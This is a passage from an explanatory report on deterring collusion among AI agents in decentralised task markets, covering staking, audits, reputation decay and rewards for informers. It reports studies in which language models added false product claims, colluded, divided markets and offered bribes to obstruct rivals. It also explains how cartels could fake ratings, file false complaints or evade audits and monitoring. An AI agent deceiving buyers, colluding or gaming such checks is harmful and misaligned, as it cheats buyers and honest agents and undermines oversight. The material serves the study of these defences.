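Someone else may own part of the stake, as with the delegated tokens on Bittensor. Suppose the cartel's members own only 10% of the $800 and their backers bear the rest of any loss. Slashing then costs the cartel $80, so audits have to expose 31% of its junk to deter it, instead of 6.1%. Backers can withdraw their tokens from a dishonest evaluator, but most of them can judge the work no better than the requester can.

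Borrowing stake weakens deterrence less when the lender demands full collateral, because the borrower still has its own money at risk. If the lender relies on a promise to repay, the borrower can take the gains from collusion, lose the borrowed stake and abandon the account.

### Paying someone to check

Auditing earns little when cheating is rare. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes a version of this problem called the verifier's dilemma. The computers that maintain a blockchain compete for rewards, and checking a long computation slows them down, so they may accept the result unchecked.

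Paying checkers a fee for each check or a bounty for each error doesn't ensure that they check carefully. A fee for each check goes to lazy checkers as well as careful ones. A bounty for finding errors works only if checkers expect to find some. If stakes deter all cheating, there will be no errors and no bounties, so checkers will stop looking and cheating will become profitable again.

Teutsch and Reitwießner's system, Truebit, plants errors to give checkers a reason to keep checking. The worker prepares a correct answer and a wrong one, and commits to both under seal. A random draw then determines which one it must submit, and about once in a thousand tasks it is the wrong one. The checkers don't know which tasks these are. Anyone who reports the planted error wins a jackpot, and the requester still gets the correct answer. If a check costs $6, the jackpot has to be at least $6,000 for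 a lone checker to break even.

A cartel might try to take the jackpot by reporting the same error from many accounts, so Truebit halves the total payout for each additional challenger. A cartel that uses two accounts receives $3,000 instead of $6,000. Workers and checkers also post deposits larger than the expected jackpot, so it doesn't pay to submit wrong answers constantly or challenge everything in the hope of a prize.

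But the halving rule also lets an attacker drive checkers out. The attacker can report one planted error a hundred times, which makes the jackpot almost worthless for everyone. If the other checkers leave, nobody will examine the attacker's next task. Teutsch and Reitwießner suggest that checkers should choose tasks at random and ignore past results. With an average of five honest checkers per task, the chance that at least one examines the attacker's task is above 99%.

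Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that for this protection the requester would have to pay a verification tax of 5 to 50 times the cost of the work, or $300 to $3,000 for the $60 complaint-sorting job. They suggest that larger deposits from workers could reduce the tax. They concede that no penalty can deter every attack, because it has to be set without knowing how much a false answer may be worth to somebody outside the system.

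Planted errors are better at exposing laziness than collusion. The worker knows when its own error is planted, and it can tell the evaluators in its cartel. Teutsch and Reitwießner expect workers to keep quiet so that they don't have to share the jackpot, but cartel members who already pool their earnings have no such reason to keep quiet. The evaluators can then report the planted errors and approve work that is actually bad. Truebit has some protection because anyone with a deposit can challenge a result, but a panel of five chosen evaluators lacks that protection.

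*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) replaces the jackpot by giving the same task to several workers, who must each submit an answer. If the answers differ, a dispute starts. This works well for computations, but two honest language models would probably sort 500 complaints slightly differently and so start a dispute. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) deals with proving that somebody has trained a model as claimed. It relies on rewards for checking, which have to be more than 1.75 times the cost of the check.

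### Faults that code cannot prove

Truebit can slash a worker's stake because each task has one correct answer, so the blockchain can settle a dispute by checking a single step, as in AgentChain. Teutsch and Reitwießner assume that this check is always right.

Filecoin, a storage network, similarly takes a provider's collateral when it fails a storage proof. Helium verifies claims of wireless coverage by having devices vouch for one another. Qazi reports that both networks have still suffered substantial attacks in which members faked locations or bought their own services. Proof that a provider completed a task doesn't show that a real customer wanted it.

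*EigenAI* (2026) describes a way to apply slashing to language models by making their output exactly repeatable. If someone disputes a result, the network picks a committee in proportion to stake. Members rerun the model and compare the outputs byte by byte. If at least two-thirds of the committee find that the outputs differ, the operator loses its stake, which the challenger and committee share. The network also runs cheaper random audits, but these deter cheating only indirectly because an audit alone cannot trigger slashing.

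Rerunning the task can expose a worker that promised an expensive model and used a cheap one. But if the worker ran the promised model and it sorted the complaints badly, every rerun will match its output and the worker will keep its stake.

Somebody therefore has to judge the work. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents post a bond before they take on high-consequence tasks, and forfeit it if an independent AI overseer finds that they acted maliciously or negligently. The paper acknowledges that smart contracts can't assess complex output by themselves and need AI judges, which would have to come from independent bodies, pass strict performance assessments and resist manipulation.

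A market without an operator may have nobody to appoint such an overseer. If it uses its own evaluators instead, the cartel can help decide whether its members are guilty. Suppose audits would expose 20% of junk, but a new panel of five from the same pool has to confirm each finding. With 30 colluders in the pool, the share of junk exposed and confirmed falls to about 17%, and the stake needed rises from $175 to $227. With 60 colluders, the share falls to about 6% and the stake needed rises to nearly $780. A cartel of that size could also convict honest workers.

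### When the cartel has a majority

Some markets count a verdict as wrong if it differs from the majority's, so evaluators lose their stakes for dissenting, whether or not they were right. With 30 colluders in the pool of 100, an honest evaluator has an 8.2% chance of sitting on a panel with at least three of them. If the cartel votes dishonestly on every panel it controls, and the market takes each dissenter's $200 stake, the honest evaluator loses an average of $16 per job it judges. Colluders who know one another can vote honestly on panels they don't control and lose nothing.

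If the winners share the confiscated stakes, the cartel earns $400 whenever it outvotes two honest evaluators, over seven times what it gains from the junk. Larger stakes would therefore make cheating more attractive. At UMA's original penalty of 0.1%, an honest dissenter with a $200 stake would lose only 20 cents, but a dishonest voter would risk no more than that.

In *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024) studied the related problem of when a blockchain can make it expensive to confirm two conflicting histories, for example to spend the same money twice, without also harming honest participants. The answer depends on how reliably participants can communicate.

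If honest participants may go offline, targeted punishment is impossible against an attacker with half the resources. Two equally large groups could each report a different history and claim not to have heard from the other. One group would be lying, but someone who arrived later couldn't tell which. Any rule that punished the liars would punish the honest group if the roles were reversed.

Budish and colleagues show that if messages arrive within a known time and honest participants stay online, slashing can work against any attacker with less than two-thirds of the stake. Their protocol needs a "certificate of guilt", which is evidence identifying at least some of the culprits. Honest participants have to receive it before the attacker can sell its stake, and then agree on new balances. If messages can take arbitrarily long, the limit falls to one-third even when honest participants stay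 online, because the attacker can show different histories to two groups and sell its stake before they compare them.

These results concern conflicting histories on a blockchain, so their percentages don't apply to panels of evaluators, but the argument about late arrivals does. When three evaluators accept a report and two reject it, the record looks the same whether the majority or the minority is lying. Two contradictory verdicts signed by one evaluator would prove misconduct, but a cartel can approve junk without any member doing this. A market can therefore lack the evidence to slash the right agents even on a perfectly secure blockchain.

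Chung and Liu-Zhang show that slashing can fail even when there is proof of misconduct, because participants who control what the blockchain records can keep their own punishment off it, however large their stakes. Punishment may then have to come from outside the blockchain, such as from a court or users who agree to move to a corrected copy.

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) includes an outside authority in its design for an economy of agents. Agents write the rules for individual tasks, but only humans can change the minimum stakes, and every agent has a human owner who is responsible for it. A majority of agents therefore cannot vote to reduce its own penalties. This makes the design less decentralised, and it also requires reliable links between agents and their owners.

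### Punishing everyone when a job fails

A market that can't identify the culprit could punish every participant. *Reliability is Blind* (Mont, Bettinger and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for computing markets that combine several suppliers' assets, such as a dataset, an application and a server. If the job fails, every asset loses part of its stake, including the ones that worked. If the job succeeds, each recovers a smaller amount.

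Let *P* be the penalty and *F* the highest acceptable failure rate. Mont and colleagues set the recovery after a success at

*FP* / (1 − *F*).

With a penalty of $100 per failed job and a target failure rate of 1%, each asset recovers $1.01 per successful job. An asset whose jobs fail more than 1% of the time loses stake on average and eventually has to leave. A reliable asset may take part in a few failed jobs, but it should recover its losses because most of its jobs succeed.

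In the simulations, each job used four assets from a pool of 100. Without penalties, between 10% and 30% of jobs failed. With a target failure rate of 1%, the rate was below 2% in about 95% of runs after about 4,000 jobs. When stakes were small, the system removed many reliable assets by chance. About 48% of the assets it removed were reliable when a stake covered only two penalties, compared with 7% when it covered ten. These percentages come from the version that selected assets without considering their remaining stake.

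Mont and colleagues tested their scheme against accidental failures and left deliberate attacks for later work. It depends on an honest record of whether each job failed. If a cartel controls the panel and accepts bad work from its own worker, the market records a success and penalises nobody. The cartel could also post sham jobs and report them as successes to rebuild its stakes. At $1.01 each, 99 sham jobs would make up for one $100 penalty.

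*Adversarial procurement in blockchains* (2026) considers a similar penalty for a group of suppliers. It finds that slashing everyone for one attacker's failure is powerful, but may make suppliers less willing to post collateral, since they can lose it even after doing their own part. A softer rule is to name several suppliers as guarantors and slash the group only if all of them fail to deliver.

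Collective punishment adds little against a cartel that has a bare majority on a panel. Suppose an outside audit shows that three colluders approved junk over the objections of two honest evaluators. If the market slashes the worker and all five evaluators, it confiscates $1,200, but only $800 of that belongs to the cartel, so the audit still has to expose 6.1% of junk to deter the cartel. The honest evaluators lose the other $400 although they voted correctly. They are also the most likely to know that the work was bad, and reporting it would cost each of them $200.

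## Does the threat of losing reputation deter collusion, and does decay help?

A good reputation works like a stake, except that the agent doesn't have to lock up any funds. An agent with a high score is likely to get more work than a newcomer, and it loses that work if it is caught cheating. But the threat is only as large as the cost of regaining the lost reputation, which for a cartel can be less than a dollar.

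### What a reputation is worth

Suppose a well-rated worker gets five jobs a week and makes a $40 profit on each. If an audit exposes its junk work, it gets one job a week for the next ten weeks and then recovers. It loses 40 jobs, or $1,600 in profit.

Call this loss *R*. It simply adds to the stake *S* in the earlier condition, so junk stops paying when

*S* + *R* ≥ 55/*q* − 100,

where *q* is the share of junk that audits expose. With no stake at all, a reputation worth $1,600 lowers the share that audits must expose from 55% to 3.2%.

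But the worker can avoid the ten weeks of rebuilding by opening a new account and buying a record. If the market counts only ratings from paid jobs, forty sham jobs with top ratings cost about 79 cents on Base, by the earlier figures. *R* is then about 79 cents, because the worker will choose the cheaper way to regain a good reputation.

| How the worker regains its standing | Cost | Share of junk audits must expose |
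|---|---|---|
| Forty sham jobs with top ratings | $0.79 | 55% |
| Payments to providers that a large buyer trusts | $291 | 14% |
| Ten weeks of honest work | $1,600 | 3.2% |

The middle row uses the price of faking first place with the largest buyer under the pooled-flow score of Ramji and colleagues. Their market sells cheap data, so the figure is only a guide to scale. A scoring rule that is harder to fake improves rankings and also makes reputation more expensive to replace, for honest and dishonest agents alike, and so more worth protecting.

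### Why newcomers have to pay

Abandoning a bad record is easy when new accounts are free, and agents' owners already have many accounts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had over 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind them. If those were all the owners, each had about 88 agents on average.

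*The social cost of cheap pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses cooperation among strangers who can easily change identity. If a market treats newcomers as well as established members, a cheat loses nothing by returning as a newcomer. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have built a record, because a cheat that starts again must then go through the same treatment again.

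The gain from cheating determines how large the dues must be. If audits expose 20% of junk and workers have no stake, a new identity has to cost at least $175 to deter junk. A newcomer could pay this by doing its first five jobs for $60 each, a price that covers its costs, and giving up $200 in profit. Honest newcomers have to pay the dues too.

Friedman and Resnick proved that no convention does significantly better than mistreating newcomers. In their model, many players meet at random, take part for a limited time, can change identity, and occasionally make mistakes. If nobody ever made mistakes, players could threaten to mistreat newcomers after any act of cheating, and the threat alone might keep everyone honest. But in a large market with mistakes, somebody always seems to have cheated, so players have to carry out the threat all the time.

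The proof concerns individuals, and a cartel can avoid dues in ways an individual can't. If newcomers must work for low fees, cartel members can hire one another's new accounts, so the $200 stays in the group. If newcomers must complete a waiting period, an owner can open fifty accounts today and have fifty established ones when it needs them. An owner can also buy an established identity, since ERC-8004 lets owners transfer agents' records.

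*Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of seminar slides on the paper, lists paying for identifiers and committing to one identifier as two other remedies. A $175 entry fee paid to somebody outside the cartel would constrain a cartel as much as anyone else, but it would also exclude honest agents that expect to earn less than $175. Commitments bind each participant to one identity, so somebody has to make sure nobody gets two.

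### When a better reputation makes betrayal more tempting

A trusted agent has more future work to lose, but it also has access to more of other people's money. *Tempting the Agent*, by Gatta and colleagues, models this trade-off.

An agent in the model has a score *F* and a track record *M*, both between 0 and 1. The score measures how good its ratings are, and the track record measures how much evidence supports them. After each round of honest work, the score moves part of the way towards the latest rating:

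new *F* = (1 − λ) × old *F* + λ × latest rating.

The track record grows in a similar way as the agent does more business. The score and the track record together determine *v*, the value of the business that customers entrust to the agent. In their simulations, Gatta and colleagues set *v* to the square root of *F* × *M*. An agent with a score of 0.9 gets 9% of the maximum business if its track record is 0.01, and 85% if it is 0.81.

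In every round the agent can stay honest and collect a fee, or betray its customers once, take a share of what they have entrusted to it, and start again with a poor reputation. The market can require a stake in proportion to the business the agent handles. For an agent that thinks only about the current round, betrayal stops paying when the stake, as a share of the value entrusted, exceeds

(θ − *f* − κ/*v*) / (1 − *a*).

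| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Share of the entrusted value that the agent can take | 0.80 |
| *f* | Fee for honest work, as a share of that value | 0.10 |
| κ/*v* | Cost of re-entering the market, as a share of the largest value the agent could handle | 0.10 |
| *a* | Cost of locking up one dollar of stake for the round | 0.05 |

In the example, the stake is 0.6/0.95, or about 63%, of the value entrusted to the agent. Suppose customers entrust $1,000 to the agent and it stakes $632. If it betrays them, it takes $800, loses the stake and spends $100 on re-entry, which leaves $68. If it stays honest, it earns a $100 fee and pays $32 for the locked capital, which also leaves $68.

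This threshold assumes that the market punishes every betrayal. As with the earlier stake condition, the stake has to be larger if some betrayals escape audits, and at least five times as large if audits expose only a fifth of them.

The threshold also leaves out future rounds, and with them the main effect of reputation, which Gatta and colleagues add in a full version of the model. This example uses numbers from their simulations, scaled so that a perfect reputation brings $1,000 of business per round. An agent can take 70% of this business or earn a 6% fee, re-entry costs $50, and the discount factor is 0.9. After a betrayal, the agent handles only $10 per round.

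With a perfect reputation and no stake, an agent earns $60 per round from honesty, worth $600 in total. Betrayal is worth about $655: $700 immediately, minus $50 for re-entry, plus about $5 from the new identity's future business. For an agent with only $100 of business per round, honesty is worth $60 in total and betrayal about $25. Agents therefore stay honest if they have less than about $446 of business per round and betray if they have more.

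This calculation assumes that a single rating hardly changes a score. The simulations give nearly the same boundary when updates are very slow, but the boundary shifts as each rating counts for more. With no stake and slow updates, temptation rises with reputation whenever θ is greater than *f*/(1 − discount factor), which is 0.6 here. A high enough fee or a patient enough agent reverses the effect.

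Stake can reverse it too. With locked capital costing 3% per round, Gatta and colleagues found that a stake of 30% removed the temptation to betray at every level of reputation. They also found that the share of possible reputations at which an agent gains by betraying generally shrank as stakes rose and as agents became more patient. This share was generally smaller when misconduct forced an agent to start again than when it could keep its identity with a damaged score. Taking a few points off a long record may therefore be a weaker punishment than making the agent start from nothing.

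Large stakes may reduce the quality of work. Gatta and colleagues prove that among agents that never betray anyone, a higher stake never raises the effort they put into their work and may lower it. Locking up more capital makes additional business less profitable, so agents gain less from a better reputation. Agents also tend to put in less effort as their score improves and more as their track record lengthens.

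### What changes when the agent has partners

Gatta and colleagues model a single agent whose ratings reflect the quality of its work, and they leave manipulated ratings to later research. Their formulas can still show how much a cartel gains from manipulation. The table gives the smallest stake that deters betrayal, calculated from the simulation's numbers for the case where a single rating hardly changes a score.

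| What happens after a betrayal | Stake needed, as a share of value entrusted |
|---|---|
| The agent restarts with 1% of the maximum business | 8% |
| The agent ignores the future | 61% |
| The agent's partners restore its full reputation at no cost | 66% |

In the first row, reputation provides most of the deterrence, because an agent that loses its business almost never regains it. In the last row, reputation provides none, because the agent's future is the same whether or not it cheats, and the market has to rely entirely on the stake. With the cheap ratings that Xiong and colleagues measured, a market that ranks agents by simple averages is much closer to the last row than to the first.

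A cartel can also recover some of the business that an exposed member loses, because some of the departing customers will hire another member. If 30% of them do, a reputation worth $1,600 to a lone worker is worth only $1,120 to the group. Someone who owns many accounts can also confine the risk to one account at a time by selling junk through it and keeping the others clean.

A cartel also breaks the model's link between work and ratings. Gatta and colleagues treat poor work as a choice that saves effort now and lowers the score later. If the evaluator and raters collude with the worker, the worker can save the effort and keep the score, unless outside buyers notice the poor work and complain.

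### Do language models respond to the threat?

These calculations assume that an agent connects its behaviour with its later loss of business. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* tested this with language models that wrote product listings for competing merchants. The researchers took real brands' catalogues and showed each model only some of a product's true features. The models were told to be honest but also to win the sale, yet 43% to 93% of the features they added were false, depending on which of six wordings of the honesty instruction they received.

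This market had an operator, which saw customers' complaints but not the truth about the products. The researchers designed a penalty for it, called CARP, that lowers a seller's reputation by

*c*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ).

Here *r* is the seller's current reputation, *D* is its complaint rate, and *c* sets the overall strength. This λ is unrelated to the one in the previous model. The threshold τ was about 7.5%, so that mistaken complaints from satisfied customers would not hurt an honest seller. The researchers set λ to about 3.6, which makes the penalty for the same excess of complaints 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with none. They assumed that customers check trusted sellers less carefully and so complain less often.

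Honest sellers kept 91% of their sales under a flat penalty and all of them under CARP. But the penalty alone barely changed how often the models lied, even though their sales fell. They became more honest only when the researchers added a note to the prompt after a seller's score dropped. The note told the seller to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider what might have reduced them, without mentioning honesty.

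When sellers also remembered the lesson for the rest of the run, the share of false claims fell by 57 percentage points for Gemma-3-27B and 62 for Llama-3.3-70B, the two models that had lied most. It fell by 17 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 34 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. A generic note given at the same moments had almost no effect. Without the memory, sellers began lying again as soon as their reputations recovered. Explaining the whole rule in the prompt from the start was also less effective. The models discussed the penalty in their reasoning, but about half of their added claims were still false.

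All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may make the connection on their own. In a decentralised market, though, nobody can insert a note into another owner's agent. An honest owner might add one to protect their business, but a cartel's owner would more likely tell its agents how to keep selling junk without losing their scores.

A reputation penalty can protect buyers even when it doesn't deter sellers from lying. CARP sent fewer buyers to sellers with bad scores, so a seller that kept lying misled fewer of them. This protection works only while the seller keeps the same identity.

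The study also covered sellers that try to exploit the rule. A perfectly calculating seller would lie just often enough to stay below the complaint threshold, and would mislead about 2% of buyers, or nearly 9% if deceived buyers complained less often. Language models told to use this strategy lied too much, lost their reputations and misled between 24% and 35% of buyers.

The researchers did not test colluding merchants. A cartel able to file false complaints could use CARP to harm its rivals, especially the best-rated ones, because the rule punishes them most severely.

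### Ratings that lose their value with time

Two of the rules that the researchers compared with CARP show why it is hard to decide how much old ratings should count. One averages a seller's whole history, so a long clean record dilutes recent complaints. The other gives recent complaints more weight, but it lets a liar that reforms regain its reputation. Reputation decay, which makes old ratings count for less over time, has to balance these effects.

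Suppose that each top rating is worth one point and loses half its value every 30 days. An agent that receives a rating every *d* days eventually has

1 / (1 − 2^(−*d*/30))

points just after each rating. With one rating a day, the total levels off at about 44. With one a week, it moves between 5.7 and 6.7, so it is usually about 6.

If the market ranks agents by total points, an agent that gets one rating a day from its cartel will therefore outrank an honest specialist that completes one large job a week. Without decay the ratio would also be seven to one, since the cartel's agent would collect 365 points in a year and the specialist 52. But decay removes the protection that a long record would give the specialist. After five years without decay, the specialist has 260 points, and a new agent with one rating a day needs about ten months to overtake it, compared with about eight days under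 a 30-day half-life.

A market that averages ratings avoids this bias, because perfect weekly ratings and perfect daily ratings both average 100. Most market operators would still want to know how much evidence supports an average, and the amount of recent evidence depends on how often an agent is rated. Weighting ratings by job value would help the specialist only if the market also charged a commission.

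Decay also reduces the weight of bad ratings, which count half as much after 30 days and one eighth as much after 90. Suppose an agent has received a rating of 100 every day, then gets ten zeros at once when customers discover that it sold them worthless work. Its weighted average drops to 81. If it keeps receiving a rating of 100 every day, which its colluding partners could supply, its average is back above 90 in just over a month and reaches 97 after 90 days.

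Slower decay for bad ratings would make a betrayal hurt an agent's reputation for longer. With a half-life of one year, a bad rating would still have 84% of its weight after 90 days. But slower decay would also prolong the damage from a cartel's false ratings of its rivals. It would also give a caught agent another reason to change its identity, and if accounts are free, the agent can escape its bad record at any time by opening a new account.

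### What decay does achieve

Decay helps against an agent that relies on good ratings it earned long ago. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* calls it oscillation when an agent builds a reputation and then exploits it, possibly repeatedly. Suppose a worker has received 500 daily ratings of 100. It then starts selling one piece of junk a day, and every customer recognises the junk and leaves a zero.

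Without decay, the worker's average falls below 90 only after the 56th piece of junk, when the worker has made $5,320 at $95 per piece. With a 30-day half-life, the average falls below 90 after the fifth piece, when the worker has made $475. Decay also limits what the buyer of an old identity can do with it.

Purchased reputation also decays. Forty fake ratings bought today will count as five in 90 days. To keep a spare identity at 44 points, an owner has to buy one new rating every day. At about two cents for a sham job and its rating, that costs 59 cents a month, or around $30 a month for fifty identities. A three-day half-life would raise the price tenfold, but a betrayal would then lose seven-eighths of its weight in nine days.

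So decay forces a cartel to keep buying ratings instead of buying them once, and how much this helps depends on the price of a rating. At current prices, a cartel can easily afford it. The worker in the last example could sell junk every day and keep its average at 90 if its partners added nine ratings of 100 for every zero. Those ratings would cost them about 18 cents a day, while the junk brings in $95. Decay would be much more of a burden if each rating required a real payment to an outsider.

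### Decay in practice

Reputation formulas have included decay for over twenty years. The beta reputation system, which Jøsang and Ismail published in 2002, keeps separate running totals of good and bad feedback, and can discount each piece of feedback a little more every time a new one arrives. In Colony, software for running organisations on a blockchain, members' reputation also fades unless they keep earning it.

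*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) adapts the beta system for AI agents. Its service, Cairn, lets an agent look up a tool, data source or other agent before using it and rate it afterwards. Ratings run from 0 to 1, and their weight halves every three days. Chard and colleagues operate Cairn as a hosted service, which issues the keys needed to submit ratings.

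Cairn starts both running totals at 1. A full-weight rating of *s* adds *s* to the good total and 1 − *s* to the bad one, and both totals drift back towards 1 with time. The average is the good total divided by the sum of the two. Cairn then calculates its confidence in that average,

*c* = *n* / (*n* + 3),

where *n* is the amount of evidence that has not yet faded. The published score is *c* times the average plus (1 − *c*) times 0.5. An agent with no ratings scores 0.5 with zero confidence, and a single rating of 0 lowers a new agent only to 0.46. One hostile rating therefore can't ruin a newcomer, as it can in a plain average.

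The same formula puts agents with little business at a disadvantage. An agent that receives a perfect rating every day has a score of about 0.72 and a confidence of 0.62 just after each rating. If it receives a perfect rating only once a week, its score peaks at 0.56 and its confidence at 0.29. By default, Cairn's recommendations leave out agents with a confidence below 0.3, so a specialist with one customer a week would never appear in them, even with perfect ratings.

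Bad scores also recover quickly. A new agent starts at 0.5, and ten ratings of 0 at once lower its score to 0.18. After nine days without any ratings, its score is back up to 0.44, so waiting is nearly as good as taking a new identity.

Chard and colleagues tested the formula in simulations with dishonest agents. Agents that gave correct answers for a while and then switched to wrong ones were caught in 95% of cases, and the rest were caught when the simulations ran longer. Flagged agents received little work, so the evidence against them decayed and they gradually got work again. They then cheated and were flagged again, so decay made the penalty temporary instead of permanent.

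The colluders in these simulations worked correctly only for one another, rated one another 1 and rated everybody else 0. Cairn detected them while they were a minority, but detection collapsed once they outnumbered the honest agents. In a separate test, attackers rated honest peers 0. Few honest agents looked bad while the attackers were a minority, but nearly all did as the numbers approached parity. An honest majority is hard to guarantee in a market where anyone can open accounts, and decay does not help. It may even make it easier for colluders to gain a majority, because old honest ratings no longer count against new fake ones.

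The way agents chose partners mattered as much as the formula. Chard and colleagues measured how well Cairn identified agents that always gave wrong answers, using F1, a measure that combines missed cheats and false alarms and equals 1 when there are neither. F1 was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured those with better scores. It fell to 0.07 when they refused to deal with anyone below a fixed score and confidence, because they stopped hiring suspects and so produced no new evidence against them.

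ERC-8183 lets requesters block workers below a chosen score. This makes each requester safer, but if all of them do it, nobody gets new information about the excluded agents. A newcomer with no ratings would also fail a confidence test. In a market with decay, some requesters therefore have to keep trying agents with poor or empty records, and they bear the harm when those agents turn out to be bad.

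Fear of losing a reputation score can also improve agents' work only if the score measures the quality of that work. Chard and colleagues had a language model rate three comments from each of 5,000 active agents on Moltbook. The agents' average ratings had almost no correlation with their karma, the site's measure of popularity. The median karma was 117 among the agents with the worst comments and 116 among those with the best, so an agent that stopped making sense would apparently have lost very little karma.

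## What can break a cartel that stake and reputation do not deter?

Stake and reputation deter a cartel only if somebody outside it can recognise bad work and prove it is bad. A market that can't count on this can try to pay a cartel member for evidence. It can also watch public data for signs of collusion, use checks that need no evaluator, or find out who owns the agents.

### Paying the first member to report

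Competition authorities have relied on informers for decades. In the United States and the European Union, the first company to report its own cartel can escape the fine altogether, while its partners pay. The offer works partly because each company fears that a partner will report first.

A task market can make a similar offer. Suppose a worker and three evaluators form a cartel, and each has staked $200. Each piece of junk earns the group $55 more than honest work, or $13.75 per member if they share equally. The market offers to let the first member who reports the cartel keep its own stake and take the other three, worth $600. That member gives up its share of later profits, so reporting pays if the cartel expects to sell fewer than 44 more pieces of junk. A cartel that expects to sell more than that can survive the offer.

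Staying loyal is worth less to a cartel member that distrusts its partners. If the cartel expects to sell 60 more pieces of junk, loyalty is worth $825 to each member. But if a member thinks there is a 30% chance that a partner will report the cartel, loyalty is worth only about $518, because the member might lose both its future profits and its stake. The member then does better by reporting.

Members can discourage informers by locking up deposits with one another. Let *R* be the reward, *L* the future profit that the informer gives up, *t* its deposit, and *a* the chance that it loses the deposit for informing. Leaving aside the fear that someone else will report first, reporting beats loyalty when

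*R* > *L* + *at*.

With 20 more jobs ahead, *L* is $275, so the $600 reward tempts members to inform. If informers always lose their deposits, $325 each is enough to cover the difference and keep the members loyal. Each extra dollar of stake the market requires would add $3 to the reward, but the members can cancel that by adding $3 to each deposit.

Liu and colleagues try to lower *a* by hiding the informer. The informer signs its report with a ring signature, which proves that somebody in a group signed without revealing who, and collects the reward at an address it uses only once. Liu and colleagues put the chance of guessing the informer in a group of ten agents at 10%. The cartel probably has better odds, because usually only its members know about the plan. Each loyal member has three suspects in a cartel of four and one in a cartel of two.

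A cartel can also punish an informer without identifying it. Its members could sign a contract that destroys all their deposits whenever the market pays a reward for reporting them, so the informer would lose its $325 even if nobody identified it. The market's best response is to make slashing after a report look the same as slashing after an audit. The contract would then have to destroy the deposits in both cases, which puts another $1,300 of the cartel's money at risk. Audits would deter the cartel if they exposed 2.5% of its junk, instead of 6.1%. However, rewards are hard to disguise on a public ledger.

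Somebody must also decide whether a report is true. Liu and colleagues assume an honest system manager, who watches whether the accused agents behave as the informer predicted. An agent that makes a false report forfeits a deposit equal to its stake. In the example, it would risk $200 to win $600, so lying pays if the judges believe more than a quarter of false reports. If the judges are five evaluators from the usual pool of 100, a cartel with 40 members in the pool has a 31% chance of a majority, so it could make money by accusing honest agents.

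Some reports of collusion can be verified without a judge. If the members have signed a contract that lets them trust each other to collude, and anyone can read it, its code may prove what they agreed to do. Members can prevent this by hiding the contract's terms.

### When there is nobody to inform

If one owner controls all the accounts, none will report the others unless the owner benefits, which a badly designed reward allows. An owner who expects an audit to expose four accounts could have one report the other three, and the market would confiscate $600 and pay it back to the same owner as a reward.

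Liu and colleagues prevent this by paying nothing for reports made after the damage has begun. A market could instead pay informers half of what it confiscates, so an owner who reported its own accounts would lose $300. That would also halve the reward for genuine informers, so a cartel would need only 22 more jobs ahead of it, instead of 44, to keep its members loyal.

Rewards for informants also do little about tacit collusion, because two evaluators that have merely learned to approve each other's work have no messages or contracts to hand over as evidence.

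### A test with simulated agents and robots

Liu and colleagues ran most of their tests in a simulation. Ten agents, controlled by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 or DeepSeek-V3.2, took tasks from a shared pool over 1,000 time steps and earned 100 units of money per task. In each cycle, the researchers randomly picked two to five agents to form a cartel. Its members either helped one another monopolise the tasks or stationed one agent where it physically blocked outsiders.

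Each agent posted a deposit, and an agent that informed on its partners could win their deposits. At the setting that makes a model's answers least random, Gemini stopped colluding when the deposit reached 1,000, and DeepSeek when it reached 2,000. At the most random setting tested, collusion fell close to zero for all three models only with deposits of 3,000 to 4,000.

Anonymity and rewards for informers both helped reduce collusion. With a deposit of 1,000, DeepSeek's collusion rate rose from 63% to 85% when informers could be identified. Without a reward, GPT-5.4's rate rose from 53% to 67% at a deposit of 500, and DeepSeek's was still 53% at a deposit of 4,000.

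These deposits were far smaller than Liu and colleagues' formula requires in the worst case, where two colluders take all the work. Each agent should then deposit half of what all the tasks would earn, and with the simulation's 1,000 tasks, that deposit could be as much as 50,000. Smaller deposits may have worked because the cartels' gains were modest, or because the models reacted to the threat without calculating.

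Blocking by a cartel of two reduced the share of tasks completed from 70.5% to 62.3%, and a valid report restored it. This is evidence that a report can undo the damage, but the researchers had included an informer in all of those runs, so the result doesn't show how often anyone would make one.

They also tried the scheme with two robot arms that competed to collect blocks and a robot car that could get in the way. Without the scheme, one arm offered the car a share of its profits to obstruct the other, and the car invited the arms to bid against each other for its help. With the scheme, the agents said they would not collude, and some looked for chances to report collusion. All of these agents were independent parties registered with the manager, which a permissionless market can't guarantee.

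### Public rules with automatic fines

Informers matter less if collusion leaves a pattern that a program can detect. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a market based on the one where Lin and colleagues had seen language models divide up two products. Two firms chose how much of each product to supply, and prices fell as total supply rose. The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three arrangements, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone and in mixed pairs.

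In the first arrangement, the firms maximised profit. In the second, their prompts also banned collusion and dividing the market. The third replaced the ban with enforced public rules. A monitoring program checked the firms' output for suspicious patterns, such as one firm dominating a product. A second program could then warn the firm, fine it and finally suspend it. The fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 75% and then 100%.

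The researchers graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe) by comparing the firms' specialisation and market shares with what competition would produce.

| | No governance | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the average grade in all six combinations of models. The written ban had mixed effects, and GPT-5 Mini's grade rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Seeing the rules did not by itself make the firms comply. The program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, and it issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

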